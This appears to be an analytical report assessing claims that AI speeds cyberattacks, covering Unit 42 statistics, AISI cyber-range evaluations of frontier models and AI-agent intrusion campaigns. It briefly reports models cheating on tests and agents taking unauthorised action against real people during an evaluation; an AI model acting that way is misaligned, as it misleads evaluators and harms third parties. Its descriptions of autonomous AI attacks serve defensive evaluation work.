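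Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders. He thinks defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks are likely to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Lucas Nelson, an investor in security companies, told Goldstein that the discovery of flaws was accelerating while repair "still moves at human speed", and called this the defining cybersecurity challenge of the next decade.

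When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it expected any advantage for attackers to be temporary. Carlini and colleagues compared the model with fuzzers, programs that feed random input to software until it crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers, as people had feared, but defenders now use them routinely to secure important open-source software. Carlini and colleagues thought attackers might gain in the short term if AI developers released their models carelessly, but expected defenders to win in the long run by fixing flaws before new code shipped. The comparison is limited because a fuzzer only finds crashes, while Mythos can also write the exploit. Anthropic also had an interest in believing that its product would eventually make the world safer.

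Galina Antova, chief executive of the start-up Kai, said defenders could gain a permanent advantage in 12 to 18 months if organisations invested in faster defence (Alspach, 2026, *AI Could Give Defenders The ‘Permanent Advantage’ Within 18 Months*). Her company sells autonomous defence, so she has a commercial interest in this forecast.

There is better evidence that defenders benefit from getting a model first. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, found that companies with access to Mythos produced more information about vulnerabilities, with no detectable loss of quality and no corresponding rise in exploitation. But the Chinese models available during the study were weaker than Mythos at finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. The result supports giving defenders a head start, but it is much weaker evidence about what will happen when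 attackers have equally good models.

Contests between AI agents come closer to testing that. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites 23 of them, in which the defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities and the attackers gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. When defenders had to keep services running and prevent every intrusion to count as successful, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The paper calls this an equilibrium, but with only 23 contests, a real advantage for either side could easily have gone undetected.

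In August, Unit 42 claimed that the balance of power had moved from defenders to attackers, as Kapko (2026) reported in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, told reporters that AI had ended a period of relative balance. Rubin's account is hard to reconcile with Arora's March essay, which described attackers as already ahead.

Unit 42 based its claim on tests of frontier models and on what it had seen attackers do with commercial AI tools. In one case, which it was still investigating, an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications and other weaknesses at a customer in less than ten hours. Rubin estimated that this would have taken at least ten days before AI. If he was right, a company that needs a day to respond could have stopped the older attack but not the new one. But this was only one case, and Unit 42's claim also relied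 on the abilities of restricted models, which most attackers did not have. To show that the overall balance had shifted, Unit 42 would have needed to measure how much faster defenders had become over the same period.

### Fighting AI with AI

Arora's main remedy is consistent with these calculations. Models that find and fix flaws reduce p, and models that read alerts improve the chance of noticing each step. Raising that chance from 20% to 40% would cut the share of ten-step intrusions that pass unseen from 11% to 0.6%. That could make a big difference, provided the company also responds quickly. Models would help less with the real-time patching he hopes for, because a hospital still has to wait until it can safely restart its machines.

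Arora said that 75% of breaches had left warning signs in the logs, but he cited only unnamed "research" for the figure. If it is right, better use of existing logs could have helped in at most three quarters of breaches. In the rest, defenders would first have needed better sensors or logging.

Even 75% is probably too optimistic, because investigators read the logs knowing that a break-in has happened. Suppose a suspicious pattern appears in 75% of intrusions and also on 5% of ordinary days. A company with one intrusion every 1,000 days would get about 50 false alarms and at most one real one. Its staff might reasonably stop paying attention to the alarms. An AI model that could check every alarm cheaply would help a lot, so the 75% figure is a decent argument for using AI in defence.

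It is a weaker argument for consolidation. Two independent tools that each detect 20% of an intruder's steps will together detect 36%, and they will completely miss only about 1% of ten-step intrusions. If the company drops one tool, the other will miss 11%. Consolidation is still worthwhile if nobody had time to read the second tool's alerts, or if combining the data reveals connections that neither tool could show alone. Lohn expects AI to be good at finding such connections in data that companies now throw away because there is too much of it. But he also warns about shared weaknesses, and an attacker who learns to evade one widely used product can evade it at every company that uses it. Sending data from several suppliers' tools to one shared store would keep most of the benefit and avoid some of this risk.

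Arora's request that AI developers consult defenders before a release has better support. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, an attacker who finds 10 of 100 flaws gets 9 zero-days if the defender has also found 10, but only 5 if the defender has had time to find and fix 50. The benefit depends on how many fixes companies install before attackers get a similar AI model, and the companies slowest to install them would gain the least.

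## The 25-minute figure: a simulation compared with real intrusions

Arora wrote that the fastest AI-assisted attacks "are already moving" from access to exfiltration in 25 minutes. The number came from a simulation that his company had reported the year before, and neither he nor the company has publicly identified a real intrusion behind it. About a fifth of the real thefts that Unit 42 investigated took less than an hour, so some probably took 25 minutes or less. But Unit 42 has not said how many of those intruders used AI.

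### From forecast to fact

The 25-minute figure began as a prediction. Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Predicts the Year of Disruption and Other Top Threats*, published in November 2024, forecast that the time from access to exfiltration would drop "as low as 25 minutes for some incidents" in 2025, but did not mention a test.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2025* (2025) describes a ransomware attack that Unit 42 simulated using generative AI at each stage. In ransomware attacks, criminals lock up or steal a victim's data and demand payment. The simulated attack went from breaking in to stealing data in 25 minutes, and Unit 42 described its findings as "lab-based results". The company's May post, *Unit 42 Develops Agentic AI Attack Framework* (2025), still called the attack a simulation but added that AI alone had produced the speed.

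The prediction and the test gave the same number. Unit 42 may have run the test first and then predicted that criminals would match it. If it ran the test afterwards, the researchers already had a number in mind and could have kept improving the attack until they reached it. Either way, the two figures do not support each other as independent estimates would.

In August 2025 Arora used the number on the American business channel CNBC. According to the Greek news site Liberal.gr, he said security companies used to have two to four days to fix a breach and now had 25 minutes. He was presenting the length of a simulated attack as the time all defenders have to respond.

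A month later, Palo Alto Networks described the speed as something criminals had achieved. It wrote in *The Ransomware Speed Crisis* (2025) that "some attacks" were over in as little as 25 minutes, including the theft of data, but it named no victim or attacker and gave no date. Further down the same post, it presented a similar speed as a forecast, writing that experts predicted some incidents could take under 30 minutes by 2025.

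Six weeks before Arora's essay, Unit 42 described the 25-minute attack as a simulation in Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* and gave separate timings for real cases. Arora had this accurate account from his own staff when he wrote that attacks were already moving at that speed. Benzinga's report, which Webull carried, misquoted him as saying that they "could" move that fast, but this wording was closer to the evidence.

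The 2025 incident report is probably also the unnamed "research" behind Arora's claim that 75% of breaches left signs in the logs. Unlike the 25-minute figure, that one comes from real cases.

### What Unit 42 disclosed about the test

Unit 42 disclosed the type of attack, the use of AI at every stage, and the start and end points of the 25 minutes. It did not say what network it attacked, who or what defended that network, which AI models it used, how much data it copied, how many attempts it made, or how much people helped.

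The time needed to steal data could depend heavily on how much is taken. In a real intrusion in 2024, the ransomware group RansomHub took 500 gigabytes from a municipal government within seven hours of getting in. Copying that much in 25 minutes would need a connection of about 2.7 gigabits per second, even if the attacker spent no time on anything else. An attacker using an AI model can find valuable files faster and take fewer of them, but is still limited by the speed of the victim's internet connection.

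Palo Alto Networks' brochure *Five Security Concerns in 2025 for CISOs and How to Address Them* (2025) refers to "internal simulations", in the plural, so the 25-minute figure could be the best of several results or a typical one. If an attack failed nine times and then succeeded in 25 minutes, the successful run would be a poor guide to what an attacker could expect, particularly on a network where each failure might raise an alarm.

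A skilled person could also have chosen each step and corrected mistakes while using AI at every stage. The May post was mostly about AI agents that could carry out an attack with little human input. The company credited this kind of automation for the simulation's speed but did not describe how the people and the software had divided the work.

The result is still plausible. A fast attack on a test network shows that a similar attack could succeed on a real network that is equally easy to get through, and many companies have such networks. The test doesn't show how often real attackers succeed that quickly.

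### Where "100x" comes from

The median time to exfiltration in the real cases that Unit 42 handled in 2024 was two days, or 2,880 minutes. That is about 115 times the simulation's 25 minutes, a ratio that Palo Alto Networks rounded to 100.

Palo Alto Networks called the test "a controlled experiment" in *2025 Unit 42 Incident Response Report* (2025), a post announcing the full report. But Unit 42 compared its laboratory result with the median of real intrusions into many different networks. To measure the effect of AI in a controlled experiment, the researchers would have attacked the same network with and without AI.

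Real intruders don't work continuously for two days. They sleep, attend to other victims, wait for a weekend when fewer staff are watching, or sell their access to somebody else. An AI agent could remove some of those delays, but a person attacking a test network wouldn't face those delays either. If a skilled person needed two hours for the same simulated attack, AI made it about five times faster rather than 100 times faster.

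The ratio also depends heavily on which real cases provide the baseline:

| Real intrusions used for comparison | Time in minutes | How many times faster the simulation was |
|---|---|---|
| Average in 2021 (nine days) | 12,960 | 518 |
| Median in 2024 (two days) | 2,880 | 115 |
| Slowest of the fastest quarter in 2024 | 285 | 11 |
| One hour, which 19% of thefts in 2024 beat | 60 | 2.4 |

In its September 2025 post, the company said attacks had accelerated "100x" from nine days to 25 minutes, although nine days is more than 500 times as long as 25 minutes. It seems to have carried over the "100x" from a different comparison.

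The lower rows are more useful to a company that wants to know how much faster its most dangerous intruders might become. They still don't isolate the effect of AI, because some of the real attackers may have used it too.

### How fast real intruders were

A quarter of the thefts in Unit 42's *Global Incident Response Report 2025* took less than five hours, compared with less than 15 hours in 2021. In the next report, the fastest quarter took 72 minutes, down from 285 minutes, and the share of thefts that took less than an hour rose from 19% to 22%.

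The 72 minutes is therefore the longest time in the fastest quarter, not the shortest time overall. If it were the shortest, no theft could have taken less than an hour. Palo Alto Networks blurred this distinction in its launch post, *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), writing that attackers needed 72 minutes "in the fastest cases". Salivio (2026), in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks now steal data in 72 minutes*, likewise attributed the figure to "the fastest intrusions", while SecureWorld correctly reported it as the time for the fastest 25%.

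The company's claim that attacks had become four times faster is also easy to misread. It is based on the time within which the fastest quarter of thefts were completed, which fell from 285 minutes in 2024 to 72 minutes in 2025. But 19% of thefts in 2024 already took less than an hour, so the share completed within 72 minutes rose by at most six percentage points. That small change was enough to produce the fourfold drop, even if most of the fast attackers had not become any faster.

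The typical theft took about two days in 2023, 2024 and 2025, according to Palo Alto Networks, so it did not get faster over that period. The figure had fallen sharply from nine days in 2021, but part of that fall may be due to a change in how the company calculated it. The company called the two days a mean in some posts and a median in its incident reports, and the two can differ a lot. If five thefts take one hour, five hours, two days, five days and 30 days, the median is two days but the mean is more than seven. If the nine days was a mean, it isn't comparable with a two-day median.

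Unit 42 also would not have seen most attacks that its customers' own staff stopped, because its cases came from calls for outside help. In the 2025 report, the company acknowledged that it had been working more with larger organisations and had chosen to emphasise cases that revealed emerging trends. A modest change in its mix of customers could move the quarter mark, because so few cases lie on either side of it.

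The cases in the 2026 report are too old to test Arora's warning about new models. The roughly 750 cases date from October 2024 to September 2025, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*. The last came six months before his essay.

### How much of the speed came from AI

In the 2026 report, Palo Alto Networks called AI a "force multiplier" and presented the fall from 285 to 72 minutes as a measurable sign of that effect. But the company did not separate intrusions involving AI from the rest, and it admitted that attackers did much of their AI work on their own equipment, where investigators could not observe it directly.

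Unit 42 did find signs of AI use in real intrusions. In one ransomware case, it recovered attack scripts with unusually thorough comments and several versions built from the same template, as an AI model might write them. In another, its negotiators noticed that the criminals' replies were suspiciously consistent in tone, grammar and timing. These are good reasons to think that attackers were using AI, but we can learn little from them about how much time it saved between entry and theft. Negotiation, for example, usually begins after the data has been stolen.

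Attackers also had other ways to move quickly. In about 65% of the 2025 cases, they got in through identity-based techniques such as stolen passwords and deception, and an intruder who can log in as an employee may have few other defenses to get past. Misconfigurations or gaps in security coverage helped the attacker in more than 90% of incidents. The quarter mark had also fallen by two thirds between 2021 and 2024, and at the end of that period Unit 42 still described criminals' use of generative AI as "more evolutionary than revolutionary".

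In a case from the 2025 report, Muddled Libra, a criminal group also known as Scattered Spider, deceived a service provider's help desk and gained control of a powerful network account within 40 minutes. Unit 42 did not mention AI in its account of this intrusion, although it has linked the group to AI-generated voices and video in other help desk scams. The group had not yet taken any data by then, so the whole theft took longer.

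The company's own specialists were later more cautious than its headlines. Andy Piazza, Unit 42's senior director of threat intelligence, said in *AI, Automation and Attacks*, a follow-up to the 2026 report, that the team had not seen a meaningful shift in what AI-enabled attackers could do. He thought media coverage made AI-enabled campaigns look more common than they were. His colleague Richard Emerson put more emphasis on the change, describing a case in which an AI agent worked through every stage of an extortion attack, though not with full autonomy, and shortened it considerably. Both agreed that attackers were mainly using AI to speed up familiar methods.

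Their view fits the timing data better than the claim of a hundredfold increase does. AI probably helped some intruders work faster in 2025, but the company's statistics cannot show how much of the change at the quarter mark was due to AI.

### Days to detect

The other half of Arora's comparison, "days", has much better support. Unit 42 reported that its customers took 26.5 days to discover an intruder in 2021, 13 days in 2023 and seven days in 2024, and Mandiant's median for 2025 was two weeks.

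Unit 42 presented the fall in average time to discovery as progress by defenders, but some of it may have come from attackers extorting victims sooner. Extortionists usually announce themselves to demand payment, so a victim who receives a ransom note on the second day learns of the intrusion then, even if its ability to detect intrusions has not improved.

In 2024, victims typically took seven days to notice an intrusion, while attackers typically needed only two to steal data. Most victims were therefore too slow to stop an ordinary human attacker, even before AI made attackers faster.

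As a rough estimate from these timings, a company that removed every intruder within two days of entry would prevent about half of the thefts if attackers kept to their 2025 speeds. Removing them within 72 minutes would prevent about three quarters, and within an hour, 78%. Cutting the response time from an hour to the 25 minutes that Arora gave on CNBC could prevent only some of the remaining 22%. For most companies, the largest gain would come from cutting it from a week to a day or two.

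### Attacks timed in 2026

Unit 42 later built Zealot, a system of AI agents, to test whether AI could carry out an entire cloud attack. One agent supervised three others that specialised in networks, web applications and cloud services. Researchers gave the system a single instruction, to steal sensitive data from a database. Zealot mapped the surrounding network, broke into a web application and obtained a login credential. After being denied access to the database, it gave itself broader permissions and copied the data.

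The theft took two to three minutes from initial access, according to daily.dev's *'Zealot' Shows What AI's Capable of in Staged Cloud Attack*, a summary of an article in the trade publication Dark Reading. Zealot would be roughly 1,000 to 1,400 times faster than a real intruder by the method that produced "100x". But cloud services are especially convenient for software agents, because almost everything a person can do in them can also be done with a command. Stealing data from a company network with old servers and several kinds of login could take much longer.

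The test conditions also favoured the attacker. Unit 42 ran Zealot in an isolated environment with deliberately placed vulnerabilities and started it on a machine already inside that environment. People sometimes had to step in when an agent got stuck, for example when it spent a long time examining an address that a human observer could see was irrelevant. If the reported time came from a run without such a detour, it shows how fast the attack can go when the agent makes good choices, and a real attacker would have to allow extra time for mistakes.

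Evidence from real victims came in August, when an attacker used AI agents against organisations that ran PaperCut, a widely used program for managing printers. GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, reported that the attacker took as little as five minutes to become a domain administrator, with control over a victim's accounts and computers. This took seven minutes at an American high school and 144 minutes in the slowest successful case.

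SC Media reported that GreyNoise had identified 395 victim organisations by name, but these times cover only 12 of them, or about 3%. GreyNoise had not seen the attacker gain this level of control at the others by the time its observations ended. The five-minute figure also excludes preparation. The attacker took almost four hours to get from an empty workspace to the first real victim, and another two to gain control of a domain.

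GreyNoise also found that the attacker sometimes left a compromised network alone for days before returning, so the 144-minute maximum must exclude that waiting time. GreyNoise's figures are therefore a good measure of how fast the attacker could work, but they are not comparable with Unit 42's two-day median, which covers all the time from the first compromise to the theft, including any idle time.

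The PaperCut campaign is the best public evidence that AI agents can take over real networks within minutes. It makes Arora's claim more believable than it was in March, but it is not quite evidence for it, because taking control of a network is not the same as copying data out of it, and the attack came five months after he wrote that such speeds already existed. Other attackers with AI agents were much slower. Unit 42's ten-hour case, also covered in SC Media's *Human attacker uses AI agents to breach enterprise network*, took about 24 times as long as the simulation.

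In late November, Unit 42 published a study of attacks it detected between July and September. The AI agents entered a command every 1.4 seconds, while a human attacker typically took 23.9 seconds, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI cyberattacks are 1600% faster than humans, Palo Alto Networks reveals*. That makes the agents about 17 times as fast. People still directed most of the attacks, often changing their instructions during the attack.

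The newspaper also reported that attackers could enter more than 800 commands in 140 minutes, which it equated with one every 1.4 seconds. But 800 commands in 140 minutes is one every 10.5 seconds. Both figures could be right if the agents worked in rapid bursts, then waited for slow commands to finish or for new instructions from a person. If the human figure also included such waiting, the agents were only about 2.3 times as fast over the whole period.

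Even a 17-fold increase in typing speed would not make an intrusion 17 times shorter. Suppose a person takes 72 minutes to steal some data, spending 30 minutes choosing and entering commands and 42 waiting for searches to finish and files to copy. An agent that chose and entered commands 17 times faster would cut the 30 minutes to less than two, but the theft would still take about 44 minutes. To finish in 25 minutes, the agent would also have to search less of the network or take less data.

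## What controlled tests of the models showed

Arora was right that the coming models would be able to carry out attacks. In April, Mythos became the first AI model to take over a simulated company network from start to finish, and by December two OpenAI models were taking over a much better protected one in every completed attempt. Neither network had anyone defending it. He was probably right about finding vulnerabilities too, but his company's evidence is harder to judge because the company published the number of flaws it had found in its own products and said little about how it found them.

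### A 32-step attack

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test frontier models, often before their release. Its early tests of hacking ability were capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the player breaks into a small system to retrieve hidden text. These puzzles lack the complexity of a real network and rarely include anyone watching for intruders, as Ghanem explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). A model could also be good at each skill separately but fail when it had to combine them over many hours.

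AISI therefore began building cyber ranges. The one it has used most, The Last Ones, simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines on four subnets (partly separated sections of the network). The attack has 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking full control of it. AISI's experts planted the vulnerabilities and arranged them into a route, which they estimate a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete. The test begins after the attacker has gained initial access.

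In each attempt the model works alone until it finishes or uses up its budget, which is usually 100 million tokens. A token is a fragment of text, often a short word, and AI developers charge by the token. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, according to AISI's *More compute, more capability*.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, was the best model AISI had tested on this range before Mythos. It completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos averaged 22 steps and finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's April report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In late April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported scores of 3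 out of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 out of 10 for a newer version of Mythos.

Ten attempts are too few to rank models that score close together. A model that finishes 3 times out of 10 could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. GPT-5.5 may have been as good as Mythos or clearly worse, and even the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer Mythos also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before, and the earlier version of Mythos had got stuck on the office computers that come before the industrial ones.

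The difference between Opus 4.6 and Mythos is easier to trust because it appears in both the average number of steps and the completed runs. Comparing these two models is also the best test of Arora's statement that the new models were "not incremental improvements". An intruder who stops at step 16 may already have done serious harm, but does not control the network. Within weeks of the essay, the best models had gone from never taking control of the network to doing so in about a third of their attempts.

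In July AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and reported their findings in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in 10 attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Its developer, Moonshot, later released the weights. Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits and produced no full exploits in 41 tasks, while the leading American models produced them in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. An agent can apparently get through a whole network by using easily exploited vulnerabilities, which is the kind of attack Arora had described.

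### Nobody watching

From the April results, AISI concluded only that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable company networks once it had access to them. The Last Ones has no security staff, none of the defensive software that companies often install, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also made sure that a route to the end existed, while a real intruder may spend days looking for a route in a network that has none.

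A rough calculation suggests that a defender could greatly reduce a model's success rate. If a company has an independent 5% chance of noticing each of the 32 steps, an intruder has a 0.95^32 chance, or about 19%, of completing them all unnoticed. A model that finishes 30% of its attempts on the undefended range would then finish only about 6% unnoticed. If the company has a 20% chance of noticing each step, the model would finish less than 0.1% of its attempts unnoticed.

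These numbers probably exaggerate the protection. AISI gave the models no reason to avoid detection, and they might attract less attention if they tried. The victims in Mandiant's investigations typically took two weeks to detect an intrusion, so an undefended range may be a reasonable guide to what would happen at many of them, though it is a poor guide for a bank with security staff on duty overnight.

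A test can also make a model look more capable than it is. AISI found that every model it checked for cheating had tried to cheat, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of completing the task as intended. Evaluators therefore have to review what the model did as well as count its successes.

### A hardened network with no planted route

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and divides its network into corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system of accounts. The company signs or encrypts its internal traffic, runs protective software on its machines and keeps a dedicated computer for its administrators' most sensitive work. AISI did not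 plant a route for the attacker. The models started with a connection to the network but no login and had to gain administrative control of the research section.

AISI published the results on 1 December. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the number of attempts comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

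| Model | Successful attacks | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated equipment fault. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. A typical run took about three times as long.

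Twelve successes out of 12 are much stronger evidence than three out of 10. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this network is unlikely to be below about 75%. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, but the institute wrote that it "was solved the first time we used it," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

The models also succeeded in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The Astra models devised new techniques to get past obstacles on Zero Energy. In May, Palo Alto Networks had written that frontier models were finding new attacks but not new attack techniques, which may have been true then.

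By December a model could take over Zero Energy, a harder network than The Last Ones, every time for a median of $168. A human expert charging $100 an hour would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours that AISI allowed for The Last Ones. In the spring, Bowley (2026) had calculated in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* that a human expert could do what Mythos had done on The Last Ones more cheaply, quickly and reliably. He had a good point about reliability, since Mythos failed seven times out of ten. Nobody has published a human time for Zero Energy, so an expert might still be faster.

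Several features of the test made the attack easier than it would be against a well-run company:

- A mistake in the set-up of a router let the models reach internal services without first taking over the machines on the outside of the network.
- AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, because it did not work properly inside the simulation.
- The machines lacked any patches issued from September onwards.
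- Protective software ran automatically, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts.
- OpenAI's usual safeguards against helping with cyberattacks were off.

AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That fairly describes the models' skill, because a larger budget, better tools or a human partner could have improved their performance. It is less convincing as a prediction about real networks, because the router mistake alone means the test does not show whether the models could have got in from outside.

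It probably mattered most that no one was responding to the attacks. The median attack took 15 hours, which is slow by the standards of Arora's essay and would give a company that answers its alarms within two hours many chances to stop the intruder. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

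But Haigh also thought that Zero Energy might be more secure than many real company networks. It was small and tidy, with none of the forgotten servers and old software that Arora had written about. Haigh thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks without human help. This is the closest official statement to Arora's claim about neglected systems, though it came eight months later and concerned models that did not exist when Arora wrote.

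Irregular, a company that tests frontier models for security risks, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model consistently discovered and exploited serious vulnerabilities but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. AISI called its own range hardened, yet the same model beat it 11 times. The likeliest explanation is that the two organisations meant different things by the word, since AISI had to leave some protections off. Irregular also found almost no progress in evading detection, with GPT-6 Astra scoring 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%. On this evidence, the models had become much better at breaking in but not at avoiding detection, so the risk to a company with people watching its network had risen less than the range results suggest.

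The tests themselves carried risks. During a routine cyber evaluation earlier in the year, AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without AISI's authorisation. The institute ran Zero Energy without internet access.

### How quickly the models improved

AISI also measures progress with a larger set of short, self-contained hacking tasks. It times human experts on some of the tasks and has experts estimate the times for the rest. It then works out a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task can be before the model's success rate drops below 80%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, meaning that it would succeed four times out of five at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

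In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it reduced the estimate to 4.7 months. Over Arora's six-month window, the time horizon would grow to 1.7 times its starting length at the older rate and 2.4 times at the newer one. Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May AISI could not tell whether they were an exception or the start of a faster trend.

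Other researchers have also found doubling times of about half a year or less. Results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply 4.2 months for software tasks. Lyptus Research, which tested hacking ability with the help of ten security professionals, estimated 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI, METR and Lyptus used related methods, so they could share some errors. AISI's estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when it left out any one model released before Mythos.

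The method stopped working well for the best models. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos completed all six every time. Its time horizon could therefore be a little longer than those tasks or many times longer.

AISI had also limited the models to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare them with older ones. When it raised the limit to 50 million, the time horizon of the best models went from about two hours to about 14, and the trend over the past year became about 60% steeper. If the 4.7-month estimate changed in the same proportion, the time horizon would double roughly every three months and grow fourfold in six. This supports Arora's forecast, because an attacker who expects to make money from a break-in has no reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens.

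Anyone following these trends in March could have predicted that the next models would be better at hacking, but not how much better. Arora's warning was closer to the actual improvement than the trends were. Open-weight models follow the same trends with a delay. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. Both open-weight models stalled before the end, so their low prices would help only an attacker for whom a partial intrusion was enough.

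### Palo Alto scans its own products

The ranges mostly measure how well a model can attack. Testing Arora's claim about finding vulnerabilities at scale requires large amounts of real software, and his company had plenty of its own. In its April guide, Palo Alto Networks wrote that frontier models had done the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in less than three weeks. Penetration testers attack a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses.

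If both figures refer to calendar time, the models were at least 17 times as fast. But the company also wrote that hundreds of its best security engineers had been assessing them. Two hundred engineers working full time for three weeks would do more than 11 person-years of work, while a penetration testing team of ten does ten person-years in a year. On those assumptions, the models would have made the work much faster without reducing the labour it took. The engineers may well have had other work during those weeks, but the company gave no figure for their hours, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether one person could now do the work of a team.

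The April guide also described how the models combined lesser flaws. In one example, they linked two medium-severity vulnerabilities and one low-severity vulnerability into a single critical exploit. A company that patches its most severe flaws first and leaves the rest for later may therefore be leaving an attacker everything needed for a serious break-in.

Palo Alto Networks reported in its May update that it had finished a first scan of more than 130 products and published 26 CVEs covering 75 separate issues. It normally published fewer than five CVEs a month. The company knew of no attacks using any of the 26 and had patches ready for all the products that customers run themselves. It credited AI models with most of the findings.

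A published CVE is good evidence that a flaw is real, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own products. But a first scan of everything would find flaws that had accumulated over years, so the total is bound to look high compared with a normal month. The number found in the second or third scan would be a better measure. The company did not say how many false alarms its engineers had to reject, what the scan cost, or how many of the same flaws an older model would have found. Without that last figure, the results show that AI scanning works, but not that the new models found more than older ones would have.

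Palo Alto Networks added that the models needed help to produce reliable results. Its engineers built scanning harnesses, software that gives a model code to examine, lets it use tools and collects its findings. They also gave the models context and information about current threats. Without context from someone who knows the product, a model that sees only a piece of code may report a flaw that no attacker could reach, or overlook one that is dangerous only because of how customers install the product.

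The company also had to use several models, because they were trained differently and each found vulnerabilities that the others missed. This is a problem for defenders, who have to pay for several scans, while an attacker needs only one model that finds something they missed.

An outsider would lack much of the context that Palo Alto's engineers could provide, so the scans are better evidence of what a well-staffed defender can do than of what a lone attacker can. Chichester, an NCSC official, described a similar experience of defensive use, saying the British government was finding vulnerabilities that would otherwise have taken weeks or months to find, as Expert Insights reported in *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To “Get Ahead”*.

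### The dispute over the 26 CVEs

The security blog flyingpenguin compared the May announcement with Palo Alto's public feed of security advisories and found only 23 CVE entries for that day. Five numbers in the sequence led to missing pages. Three of the 23 entries concerned a product line Palo Alto had acquired with the security company CyberArk, although Palo Alto said its total excluded CyberArk's vulnerabilities. Removing those three leaves 20 entries, or 25 even if all five missing ones were genuine.

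The company may have held some entries back while another supplier prepared a patch, or it may have counted differently. The discrepancy is a fair criticism of the announcement, but it makes little difference to the result. Twenty CVEs are still at least four times the usual monthly number. Even if AI found just 11 of them, a bare majority, that would be more than twice a normal month's total.

Flyingpenguin also objected that Palo Alto had rated none of the flaws critical. CVSS, a standard scale for scoring vulnerabilities, runs from 0 to 10, and a score of 9 or more counts as critical. In the blog's own table of the advisories, the labels Palo Alto gave the 23 entries were lower than their scores would suggest, which makes the objection less persuasive.

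| Score | Usual label | Number of CVEs | Palo Alto's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 to 10 | Critical | 3 | High |
| 7.0 to 8.9 | High | 17 | Medium |
| 4.0 to 6.9 | Medium | 3 | Medium (2), low (1) |

The three highest-scoring flaws each scored 9.2, and an attacker could use any of them without logging in. Palo Alto labeled another flaw "critical" that month, which scored 9.3 and was already being used by attackers, so the company probably considers known attacks when it chooses a label. If so, part of the reason none of the 23 flaws was labeled critical is that the company found them before anyone else used them, which was the purpose of the scan.

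By the blog's count, nine of the 24 entries, which include a bulletin about Google's Chromium browser software, involved flaws that attackers could use only under certain conditions. An attacker might need an administrator's login, for example, or already have access to the victim's computer. These flaws would be of little use for breaking in, but they could help an intruder who was already inside.

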